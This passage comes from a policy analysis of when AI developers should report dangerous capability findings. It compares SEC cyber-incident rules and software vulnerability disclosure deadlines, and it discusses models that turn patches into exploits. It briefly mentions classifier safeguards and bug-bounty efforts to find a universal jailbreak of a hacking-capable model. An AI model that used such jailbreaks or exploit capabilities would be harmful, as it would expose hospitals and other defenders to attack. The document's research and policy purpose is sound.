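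These results carry over to AI only in part. Most Form 8-K events have a date that nobody disputes, such as the signing of a contract, and Lerman and Livnat measured delay from that date. A dangerous capability finding is more like a cyberattack, because the company has to interpret what it has seen. Lerman and Livnat also left amended notices out of their sample, so we cannot tell from their study whether haste led to more mistakes.

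Investors found the quick notices useful. Trading volume around the filing date was more than 50% above normal, and the later quarterly and annual reports did not become less informative. Lerman and Livnat suggest that investors used the full reports to interpret the earlier notices. *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* found that abnormal share returns around earnings announcements were 36 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower after 2004, and gives the faster notices as a possible cause. The notices may have given investors some of the news before the earnings announcements.

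By contrast, the findings of *The SEC Form 8-K* (2014), an empirical study in a law review, seem to support the theory that the growing number of mandatory notices has desensitised investors and made each notice less informative. This is less of a concern for AI because a few frontier developers might produce dozens of notices a year, not tens of thousands. However, a small state office could still struggle with dozens of poor notices.

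Even four days leaves room for abuse. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) studied 15,419 notices where company insiders had traded shares between the event and the filing. The insiders beat the market by an average of 42 basis points per trade, or $42 on every $10,000. Their open-market purchases, which are rare in that period, beat it by 163 basis points. As Posner notes, they were also right more often than not about which way the notice would move the share price. The sample contains only notices with insider trades, so the gains are not averages across all filings. According to Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information*, the study did not examine whether anyone had broken the law. An AI developer could profit from a gap in other ways, such as by closing a funding round or signing a large customer before either side's competitors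 hear about the finding.

### The attacks that companies kept quiet

The strongest evidence against letting managers decide when disclosure is required comes from cyberattacks that companies did not report. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne describe their study of attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They separated attacks that the company disclosed from those it knew about but withheld until someone else discovered them, then measured how far the share price fell after the news came out.

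| | Fall over three days | Fall over one month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| The company withheld it and outsiders found it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The larger falls suggest that companies had withheld the worse attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the secrecy, which would exaggerate the difference. But the pattern held under other measures of severity, including an index based on the type of data, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach.

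The researchers estimated from the price falls that managers disclosed an attack once investors thought it at least 40% likely that one had happened. The estimate relies on a model of managers' incentives, so it is only a rough guide. They also compare about 300 disclosed attacks with more than 20,000 breaches that Verizon counted across the US private sector, but this is much weaker evidence of concealment because the larger number includes private companies and minor breaches. When the SEC wrote Item 1.05, it cited this research and a report from the security company Bitdefender to support its claim that companies may be under-reporting.

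A clear duty to report attacks seems to deter managers from trading on news of them. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to do so when state law plainly required them to report the attack, and more likely to trade on attacks they had withheld when reporting was left to their discretion.

Companies face even less pressure to disclose AI findings than breaches. Outsiders sometimes expose a breach because customers notice fraudulent charges or hackers boast about the attack, but they are much less likely to discover the result of a private test on an unreleased model.

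### Delay for national security, and a complaint from a ransomware gang

A company can postpone its public notice under Item 1.05 if the US Attorney General determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The SEC allows a delay of up to 30 days, and up to 30 more after a second determination. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days, but only for national security reasons. The SEC must approve any extension beyond those 120 days. Other agencies can ask for a delay only through the Attorney General, because the SEC wanted a single point of contact.

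AT&T made the best-known use of this provision. On April 19, 2024, it learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T filed on July 12, 84 days after it learned of the claim.

An AI rule could borrow the fixed steps and the requirement that somebody outside the company approve each one. But the delay should apply only to publication, because officials cannot judge whether a finding is too sensitive to publish until the developer has told them about it. When the SEC wrote Item 1.05, another rule already required telephone companies to report breaches of certain customer data to the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days, then wait seven more before telling customers or the public.

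An outsider can also use a disclosure deadline against a company. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not reported the attack within four days. The gang was wrong, because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until December 18, and the four days would have started only when MeridianLink decided that the attack was material. Outsiders cannot see that decision, so it is hard for them to show that a company is late. If the trigger were an event that left a written record, an overseer could at least check a complaint from an employee or an outside tester.

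### Calls for repeal

Five banking and finance associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to reconsider the cyber rule. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) returned to the subject in April 2026 and also asked the SEC to rescind Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. According to LexBlog's summary, the associations argue that Item 1.05 makes companies disclose too early, gives investors less useful information and exposes companies to class actions based on incomplete notices. They say other rules and voluntary notices under Item 8.01 would still protect investors. If the SEC will not repeal the requirement, they want a narrower definition of an incident.

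The SEC has shown no sign yet of planning to do either. It has proposed a package of disclosure reforms, but they concern executive and director pay (SEC, 2026).

The UnitedHealth case supports the associations' objection to public notices that companies write before they know much. But relying on voluntary notices would bring back the conditions in which companies hid their worst attacks. An AI rule can avoid most of this conflict by keeping the first notice confidential. Shareholders cannot sue over a notice they have not seen, though they might obtain it later.

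### Three possible triggers for AI

A lawmaker could start the deadline when credible evidence of a dangerous capability first appears, when a test result crosses a set threshold, or when managers decide the finding is real. In the hypothetical hospital evaluation, volunteers entered two networks without the model and up to nine with it, which is below the threshold of ten. OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and confirmed them on September 1. The table applies a four-business-day limit to both cases.

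| Trigger | Hospital evaluation | Notice on Astra due |
|---|---|---|
| First credible evidence | Starts at seven or nine networks | August 12, or earlier if OpenAI had credible evidence before August 6 |
| Crossed threshold | Never starts | September 8 |
| Management decision | Starts whenever managers decide | September 8, if they decided on September 1 |

The September date falls five days after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI gave notice on August 7, before all of these deadlines, but a less forthcoming company could have complied with either of the later triggers and told nobody until customers were using the model.

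Of the three triggers, a management decision is the closest equivalent of the materiality determination, but it is also the worst, because managers are likely to most want to postpone decisions about the most serious findings. The EU Code of Practice's deadline for updated reports has the same weakness.

A crossed threshold is a clearer trigger, and the research on insiders suggests that people respond to clear duties. But the SEC's objection to numbers applies here too, because a score of nine networks is almost as worrying as ten. Developers also set their own thresholds and decide how hard to test, so one that stops testing after seven networks would never reach a threshold of ten.

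Requiring disclosure at the first credible evidence gives the earliest warning but the most false alarms. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues showed that expert ratings alone can mislead. Small tests also produce flukes. If the model in the hospital evaluation made no difference, a gap as large as seven networks against two would still occur about 13% of the time, and one as large as nine against two about 3% of the time.

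How much doubt should a developer tolerate before it reports? Let p be the chance that further testing will confirm the finding, B the benefit of an early warning if it does, and C the cost of a false alarm if it does not. Reporting early is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If an early warning does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the developer should report any finding with more than a 10% chance of being real. If the two are equal, it should wait until the chance passes 50%. Nobody has good estimates of either, but the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who receives the notice. A false alarm to a few officials wastes some hours of their work, while a public one can send thousands of hospitals looking for a threat that does not exist and make them slower to respond next time. The standard of proof should therefore be much lower for a confidential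 first notice than for a public one.

First credible evidence is the best trigger of the three, provided that the rule ties it to events with a date. The deadline could start when a result passes an alert mark that the developer set before testing, somewhat below its danger threshold. In the hospital case, that mark might be six networks. The deadline could also start when an internal or outside tester records positive evidence that the model may have the capability and says that the developer cannot rule it out. At the latest, it should start when the developer tightens security or safeguards because of a result, since it would then be hard to argue that there was nothing to report. OpenAI took such a step in August, and Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.1 while it was still unsure.

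The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay are easy to adapt to AI developers. A developer should not raise the alert threshold after seeing the scores, postpone its safety committee's meeting, or add a stage of review between its testers and the people who send the notice. No definition of the trigger can stop a developer from avoiding it by testing less.

### A provisional notice and a confirmed report

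An early trigger works best with a short provisional notice followed by a fuller report. Item 1.05 already allows a version of this, since companies can file an incomplete first notice and amend it later. The SEC's experience with it suggests three changes.

Companies need a separate label for provisional notices. Microsoft and UnitedHealth wanted to report attacks before they were sure the attacks were material, so they used Item 1.05, the heading for material attacks. SEC staff then had to ask companies to separate provisional notices from notices of material attacks. An AI developer should be able to mark its first notice as unconfirmed, and the rule should state that sending it does not concede that the model is dangerous. Item 1.05 similarly allows a company to alert the government and other companies before it decides whether an attack is material, and the alert does not by itself count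 as a determination of materiality.

The follow-up report also needs a fixed date. An amendment under Item 1.05 is due four business days after the missing information becomes available, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. An AI rule could instead require the follow-up report 30 days after the provisional notice, whatever the developer has learned by then. OpenAI took 26 days to move from "cannot rule out" to confirmation on Astra. One case is weak evidence for a 30-day limit, and tests that recruit many volunteers may take longer. A developer that needs more time should say in the follow-up report which tests remain and when it will finish them.

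Finally, the second report must let the developer confirm the finding, withdraw it, or explain that it is still unsure. A developer in the position that Gupta and colleagues describe would withdraw most of its warnings, and the officials who received them would know to stop preparing. Under a rule that accepted only confirmed findings, Anthropic might have had nothing to send about Mythos 5.1. Under the rule proposed here, it would report that it was still unsure about the threshold and had applied the safeguards anyway, and it would update the report once better tests resolved the question.

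The exact length of the first deadline matters less than the trigger. Companies have shown that they can publish a notice within four business days, and a confidential notice of about a page should take less work. The 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois set for incidents is therefore probably feasible too. A 72-hour deadline would usually bring the notice forward by one to three days compared with four business days. Starting the deadline at the first conclusion instead of the confirmation would have brought Astra's notice forward by 27 days.

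## Choosing the delay before publication: evidence from software vulnerabilities

A disclosure rule must specify when the public learns of a finding that officials have received in confidence. Software security researchers have argued over the same choice for decades. The best-known research groups now set a deadline of between 45 and 120 days after they report a flaw, and they usually publish at least some details then even if no patch exists. These deadlines make vendors (the companies and volunteer projects that maintain software) work faster, but they also leave more users exposed to unpatched flaws. AI has made it harder to keep unpublished flaws secret, and in November 2026 two prominent groups announced that they would cut their deadlines to as little as 30 days.

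### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that many hospitals run. Under coordinated disclosure, the case usually goes through four steps.

1. Report. The researcher privately sends the vendor a technical description, often with code that demonstrates the flaw, and names a publication date.
2. Embargo. The vendor confirms the flaw and works on a fix while the researcher keeps quiet. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator to step in. The coordinator may also tell others who can help, such as makers of related products.
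3. Patch. The vendor tests the fix and releases it. If other companies have built the software into their own products, they must pass the fix on to their users too.
4. Publication. The vendor or coordinator issues an advisory, and the researcher publishes the technical details. Attackers can read them as well, so users who have not installed the patch are in more danger than before.

Disclosure practice varies. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

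An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. *Disclosure Timing*, a guide from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that adversaries do not care what date the vendor and the researcher have agreed on. Another researcher may also find the flaw during the embargo and would be free to publish it.

### The deadlines in late 2026

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. CERT/CC will publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It argues against a shorter period, saying that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that less time "won't realistically help the problem".

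Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, followed a rule known as "90+30" from 2021 until last month. The vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes on day 90 whether or not the vendor has released a patch. This 90-day period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

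For now, the new rule is better for fast vendors and worse for slow ones than 90+30 was. Under 90+30, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, which gave users 30 days to install it. They now have until day 90, or 43 days. If the patch comes on day 90, users have no time to install it before publication, where they previously had 30 days.

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers, allows more time. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. If the vendor has gone silent by then or has no reasonable explanation for the delay, the group publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as revised in March 2026, also allows 120 days.

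AI developers now set their own disclosure deadlines because their models find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports on or after January 1, 2027.

| Organisation | Deadline in December 2026 | If attackers are already using the flaw | Announced change |
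|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to publish sooner | – |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 60 days from February 2, 2027, and 30 days from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 7 days | 30 or 45 days from January 1, 2027 |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 30 days to replace a faulty patch for a critical flaw | – |

### Why the best delay is neither zero nor unlimited

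The standard economic treatment is Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a planner acting for the public chooses the protected period, the time the vendor has before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses when to release the patch. Because the vendor bears only part of the losses from attacks, it typically patches later than is best for the public. The planner can push it to patch sooner by shortening the protected period.

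A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The vendor releases the patch on day *t*. Rushing is expensive, so the patch costs $36 million divided by *t*, which is $1.2 million on day 30 and $300,000 on day 120. While the flaw is secret, attacks cost an average of $10,000 a day, because a few attackers may find it independently. If the flaw is public but unpatched, they cost $160,000 a day. Losses from attacks stop when the patch comes out.

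total cost = $36,000,000 / t + $10,000 × (secret days before the patch) + $160,000 × (public days before the patch)

Suppose the vendor bears a quarter of the losses, through lost customers and a damaged reputation. By waiting one more day, it saves about $36,000,000 / t² on the patch. If there is no deadline, the extra day costs it $2,500, a quarter of $10,000, so it keeps waiting until

36,000,000 / t² = 2,500, which gives t = 120

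Counting everyone's costs, the extra day costs the full $10,000, and the same calculation gives t = 60. After publication, the vendor's share rises to $40,000 a day, so the vendor will meet any deadline of 30 days or more. Working faster than that would cost it more than it saves.

| Protected period | Patch released | Cost of patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $6.0 million |
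| 15 days | Day 30 | $1.2 million | $2.55 million | $3.75 million |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $0.4 million | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Unlimited | Day 120 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |

Immediate publication is the worst choice because even a vendor rushing to release a patch needs 30 days, and users are exposed throughout. An unlimited embargo is also a mistake because the vendor gains by waiting from day 60 to day 120. Waiting saves it $300,000 on the patch and adds $600,000 of losses, of which it bears only $150,000. In this example, it is safer to set the deadline too long than too short. A deadline 30 days longer than the best one costs $100,000 more, while one 45 days shorter costs over $2.5 million more.

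A vendor that bore all the losses would patch on day 60 without a deadline. Deadlines therefore matter most where customers cannot see the danger or cannot easily leave the vendor. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, and that the planner can set a shorter period when some users have a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature. However, the presence of those users can leave everyone else worse off.

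The example assumes that users install a patch the day it comes out. In practice, the median time to patch a known exploited flaw is 87 days, according to a Moody's study reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Vendors patch a flaw sooner once it is published. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus and found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, half of patches would arrive within 69 days, and at 2.5% a day, half would arrive within about 28. The study also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC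 had not disclosed.

A disclosure deadline works mainly as a threat, and the best test of that threat comes from the Zero Day Initiative. On August 4, 2010, it announced a six-month deadline for vendors, who had previously had no limit. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, compared flaws the Initiative reported in the 87 days after the announcement with flaws from an equal period about nine months earlier.

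| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median time to patch or publication | 190 days | 118 days |
| Took longer than six months | 52% | 26% |
| Published without a patch | 1 (2%) | 12 (15%) |

The difference in the share of slow cases is far too large to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The last row shows the policy's downside: some vendors missed the deadline, and the group published anyway. Of 172 older flaws still pending when the policy began, the group eventually announced 29 without a patch.

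McQueen and colleagues doubted that much shorter deadlines were practical. CERT/CC had used a 45-day deadline since 2002, and Google had recently announced one of 60 days. But in a sample of 473 flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, only 15% of cases finished within 45 days and 17% within 60, and the median time was 140 days.

Vendors later fixed flaws much faster. Google Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) reports that after February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days. They fixed another 238 during a 14-day grace period, and only 60 became public without a patch. Many of these reports went to rich companies such as Apple, so small vendors might do worse. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months or never came.

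The Zero Day Initiative shortened its disclosure deadline from 180 days to 120 after reviewing its data. Its *New disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* credits the change with helping to reduce the time vendors took to fix bugs. A deadline that looks impractical today may therefore be achievable in a few years, if the current one is shortened in steps and someone checks the results.

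Some vendors patch quickly without a deadline. McQueen and colleagues tracked 15 flaws that contestants exploited publicly at the Pwn2Own hacking competition between 2007 and 2010, when no deadline applied. Vendors fixed ten of them in 8 to 83 days, probably because of the press attention. But the other five were still unpatched at least 310 days later, so publicity was an unreliable substitute for a deadline.

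Deadlines can also lead vendors to fix less serious flaws first. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize the flaws it reports over others that come without a deadline. If the others were more serious, users were exposed to them for longer, and the statistics on deadlines would not show this. An AI developer with a strict deadline for cyber findings might similarly neglect biology findings that had none.

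### What attackers do with published details

Attackers benefit most when working attack code appears before the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited (a different set from McQueen's). When the code came first, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Security teams also took longer to deal with these flaws, even once a patch existed. The researchers caution that published code also helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so some of the apparent rise in attacks may be due to better detection.

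Google Project Zero used to argue that its deadlines gave attackers little help in the short term. It typically published only one link in the chain of flaws that an attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another way in. That argument depends on attack code taking a lot of work to write. By 2017, experts could already write it fairly quickly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that they took a median of 22 days once they had a usable flaw.

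AI has since made it much faster to turn a patch into an attack. Silvanovich now treats the time between the two as roughly zero, because a language model can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. In *Google*, a news story on research by the company's threat intelligence group, Greig (2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group attributes the increase to faster attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in unexpected attacks.

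Other measurements of attackers' speed seem to conflict. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Zafran's *google confirms ai built a zero day for mass exploitation* cites data from the security firm Mandiant showing that the time to exploitation fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, so the average attack now starts before disclosure. But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Only 23% were confirmed within a week.

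The figures count different things. The government catalogue includes many old flaws and records when officials confirmed an attack, which may be long after the first one. It is a poor measure of how quickly attackers act now, but it does show that a published flaw can remain dangerous for years. Nearly half of the flaws in Heaton's sample took more than a year to reach the catalogue.

### How long a secret lasts

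An embargo protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw. The main threat is rediscovery, when somebody else finds the same flaw independently. Before AI could search for flaws, rediscovery seemed slow. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 pieces of attack code from 2002 to 2016, all for flaws that had no patch when their owners acquired them. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

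If the 5.7% were spread evenly over the year, about 1.4% of flaws would become public during a 90-day embargo. This probably understates the danger, because the data would not include flaws that a criminal or spy agency also found and kept quiet about. Still, at a yearly rate this low, a few extra weeks of secrecy added little risk.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the rate of rediscovery is now much higher. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the frontier could find 95 real flaws that AI had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all the models together found 85. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66 in total. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported weaker results on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. The best model found three, the next found one and the last found none. That test was small, and it counted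 a success only if the model identified the flaw's location, its cause, how an attacker could trigger it and what harm would follow.

In both experiments, the researchers knew that each flaw existed. Criminals have to choose where to look among a vast amount of software, so these percentages don't measure how often criminals rediscover a flaw during an embargo. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery in practice but has not published a rate.

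### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Silvanovich gives two reasons for changing Project Zero's rule. The first is that attackers can read a patch almost immediately, so there is little point in withholding the details for 30 days after its release. The second is that attackers are more likely to find the flaw on their own, so the vendor should have 30 days to write the patch instead of 90. The field data from Google's threat intelligence group mostly support publishing the details sooner after a patch. The case for the shorter patch deadline rests on attackers finding flaws independently, for which there is less evidence.

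In the example above, if attacks on published flaws caused twice the losses, the best deadline would still be 60 days, because the vendor would meet it and no user would face a public, unpatched flaw. But if rediscovery raised the losses during secrecy from $10,000 to $40,000 a day, the best deadline would fall to 30 days.

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately could hurt users by revealing unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that some companies would give up on a deadline they could not meet. The reductions planned for 2027 and 2028 respond to these objections.

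A uniform deadline causes more trouble when flaws are hard to fix. Suppose the patch in the example cost four times as much to make at any given speed. Under a 30-day deadline, the vendor would not release it until day 60, and the total cost would be $7.5 million. A 120-day deadline would reduce that to $2.4 million. Anthropic therefore agrees on separate dates with vendors for flaws in critical infrastructure and in technical standards. When it announced the shorter periods, it also gave vendors another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed its 90-day limit.

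The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity does not change the chance that attackers will find the flaw. Anthropic gives serious flaws less time. Anthropic's approach fits the model better, since the expected loss from each day of secrecy depends on the harm from an attack as well as its likelihood. But people can dispute how severe a flaw is, and Project Zero, which now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, wanted a rule that software could apply automatically.

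### Early notices without details

Researchers can also announce that a flaw exists long before they explain it. In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing a notice of each flaw about a week after reporting it to the vendor, and it still does so under its new rule. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks", which the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

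The notices are mainly for companies that build other vendors' code into their own products. These companies can then ask the vendor about a fix they might otherwise not hear about for months. Willis says the notices contain nothing likely to help attackers find the flaw.

CERT/CC gives the opposite advice, "Don't tease", because in its experience a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can often find it. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expresses mixed feelings about the notices, which put pressure on vendors but could cause needless panic because they omit the flaw's severity.

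How much a notice helps attackers depends on how precisely it identifies the flaw. Apple's entry "macOS Frameworks" covers a great deal of code, whereas the name of a single feature would let attackers direct their models to the relevant code, and *HoF-Bench* suggests that such a search can be inexpensive. OpenAI's August notice on Astra, which gave no scores, was closer to the Apple entry. An AI notice should also state the level of concern, as OpenAI's did, which would answer Schneier's objection.

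### What an AI disclosure rule can borrow

The structure of software disclosure deadlines applies better to AI capability findings than their length, which does not transfer directly. The periods of 45, 90 and 120 days all reflect how long vendors need to write a patch, and many capability findings have no patch to wait for.

A rule should set a date on which the redacted public version of the report comes out unless somebody has a good reason to stop it. The period before publication should start on a day that nobody can dispute, such as the day officials receive the developer's provisional notice. Project Zero used to negotiate with vendors, sometimes through several rounds of messages, over whether they had really fixed a flaw, but its deadline no longer depends on that question. An AI rule that kept a finding secret until the developer had "adequate safeguards" would invite the same argument,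 and the developer would have a reason to prolong it.

Publication should come sooner if secrecy has already failed. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows release of a flaw's details immediately if somebody else makes them public, and after seven days if attackers are using the flaw. For AI, the equivalents would be a leak of the finding, another developer's publication of the same result, or evidence that criminals are using the capability. A leak should not lead to publication of the whole finding, though. If a newspaper reports only that a model can break into hospital networks, officials can confirm that and tell hospitals what to do without revealing how the testers got the model to do it.

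Extensions should be possible but rare. Project Zero grants one only when publication is likely to cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent, and it records each one publicly. It has granted five in 12 years, including one that allowed 216 days for the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown. CERT/CC would also delay publication if a vendor is still making progress in good faith, or if somebody discovers late that more products depend on the faulty code. When the parties disagree, it recommends asking a neutral third party.

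An outside decision-maker is even more important for AI. In software, the researcher who wants to publish and the vendor who wants more time usually belong to different organisations, and each limits the other. An AI developer that tests its own model fills both roles, so it would be granting itself extensions. The rule should require the developer to ask an official for any extension in writing, before the deadline, and to explain what the extra time would achieve.

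Suppose an official receives a provisional notice on March 1, 2027, under a rule with a 90-day default. The public version is due on May 30. On May 10 the developer asks for 30 more days because hospitals are still installing a defence. If the official agrees, the new date is June 29, and the official announces the extension without describing the finding. If criminals start using the capability on June 5, the public version comes out by June 12. If the official had refused or not answered, the May 30 date would have stood.

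## Adjusting the delay when a finding cannot be patched

When a capability finding cannot be patched, a disclosure rule must set the publication date on some other basis. The best guide is the progress of whoever can reduce the danger, which may be the developer or the people who run the systems at risk. There may also be nobody who can reduce it. The date should also depend on how soon another developer will build a model with the same ability.

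### Who can reduce the danger

| Who can act | Example | When the embargo should end |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, by changing safeguards | A model that runs only on the developer's servers | When the developer releases the model, or on the default date if that comes first |
| Outside defenders, by changing their systems | A model that can find flaws in the software hospitals use | When most of the important systems have protection, when a rival model is close, or on the default date |
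| Nobody quickly | An ability in weights that anyone can download | Within days for a warning and defensive advice, and not at all for details that mainly help misusers |

A developer can act alone while it controls all access to the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills, behind classifiers (separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model). Anthropic reported that outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards in general), although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. If the safeguards hold, publishing the finding does little harm because readers cannot use the ability. The embargo should still end on a set date or at release, not when the developer judges its own safeguards adequate.

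When outside defenders have to act, the embargo should last until they have installed their protections, rather than ending when a patch is released. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks on its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. GLM-5.3 built attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The same applies to the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026, because users have to replace the affected systems.

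Once a capable model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. There is then no point in waiting for the danger to shrink, and defenders should be told of the finding at once. If the finding comes before the weights are released, the developer can still delay the release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Maintainers take about two weeks to patch a single serious flaw.

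The answer can also change over time. A danger that one developer can contain today may become impossible to contain quickly once a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

### The 2020 argument against copying software norms

Researchers were arguing about disclosure delays before any model could hack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but delayed releasing its largest versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security when they said that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them complained that software researchers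 often wait only about a month before disclosing.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that both sides were relying on a poor analogy. Publishing knowledge helps attackers if they would not have found it themselves and can use it. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing helps defenders only if a good defence exists and can spread. Software often meets both conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch in weeks and send it to everyone over the internet.

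Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits instead of code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Employees recognise their boss by voice, and no update can quickly change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

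Later events support the claim about slow adaptation. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release makes the same point, that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Even software now fits the easy case less well, because models find flaws faster than people can fix them. A patch that takes two weeks to write may wait months for someone to start on it.

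The Goldilocks zone has also grown. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies by giving two commercial models vague instructions. A person like that could not have used a technical paper in 2020, but might be able to now with a model's help.

Uren concludes instead from the case that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on defence. If attackers will soon have the ability anyway, secrecy protects less than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. They answered a similar objection by arguing that a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make, rather than excuse publication by saying that someone else will publish. A lawmaker can make that decision for every developer under the law, but not for developers in other countries,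 so the lawmaker should consider foreign developers' progress when setting a delay.

Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about research papers, code and weights, which reveal far more than a notice that a model passed a threshold. Their argument is strongest against publishing details, and stronger for biology than for hacking, because a hospital can disconnect a vulnerable machine but has no quick defence against a virus that lacks a vaccine. If testers find that a model with public weights can help with a biological weapon, a public notice naming the model may help misusers choose it while giving defenders little they can act on. Officials should hear at once, but the public notice may have to omit the model's name.

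### Project Glasswing

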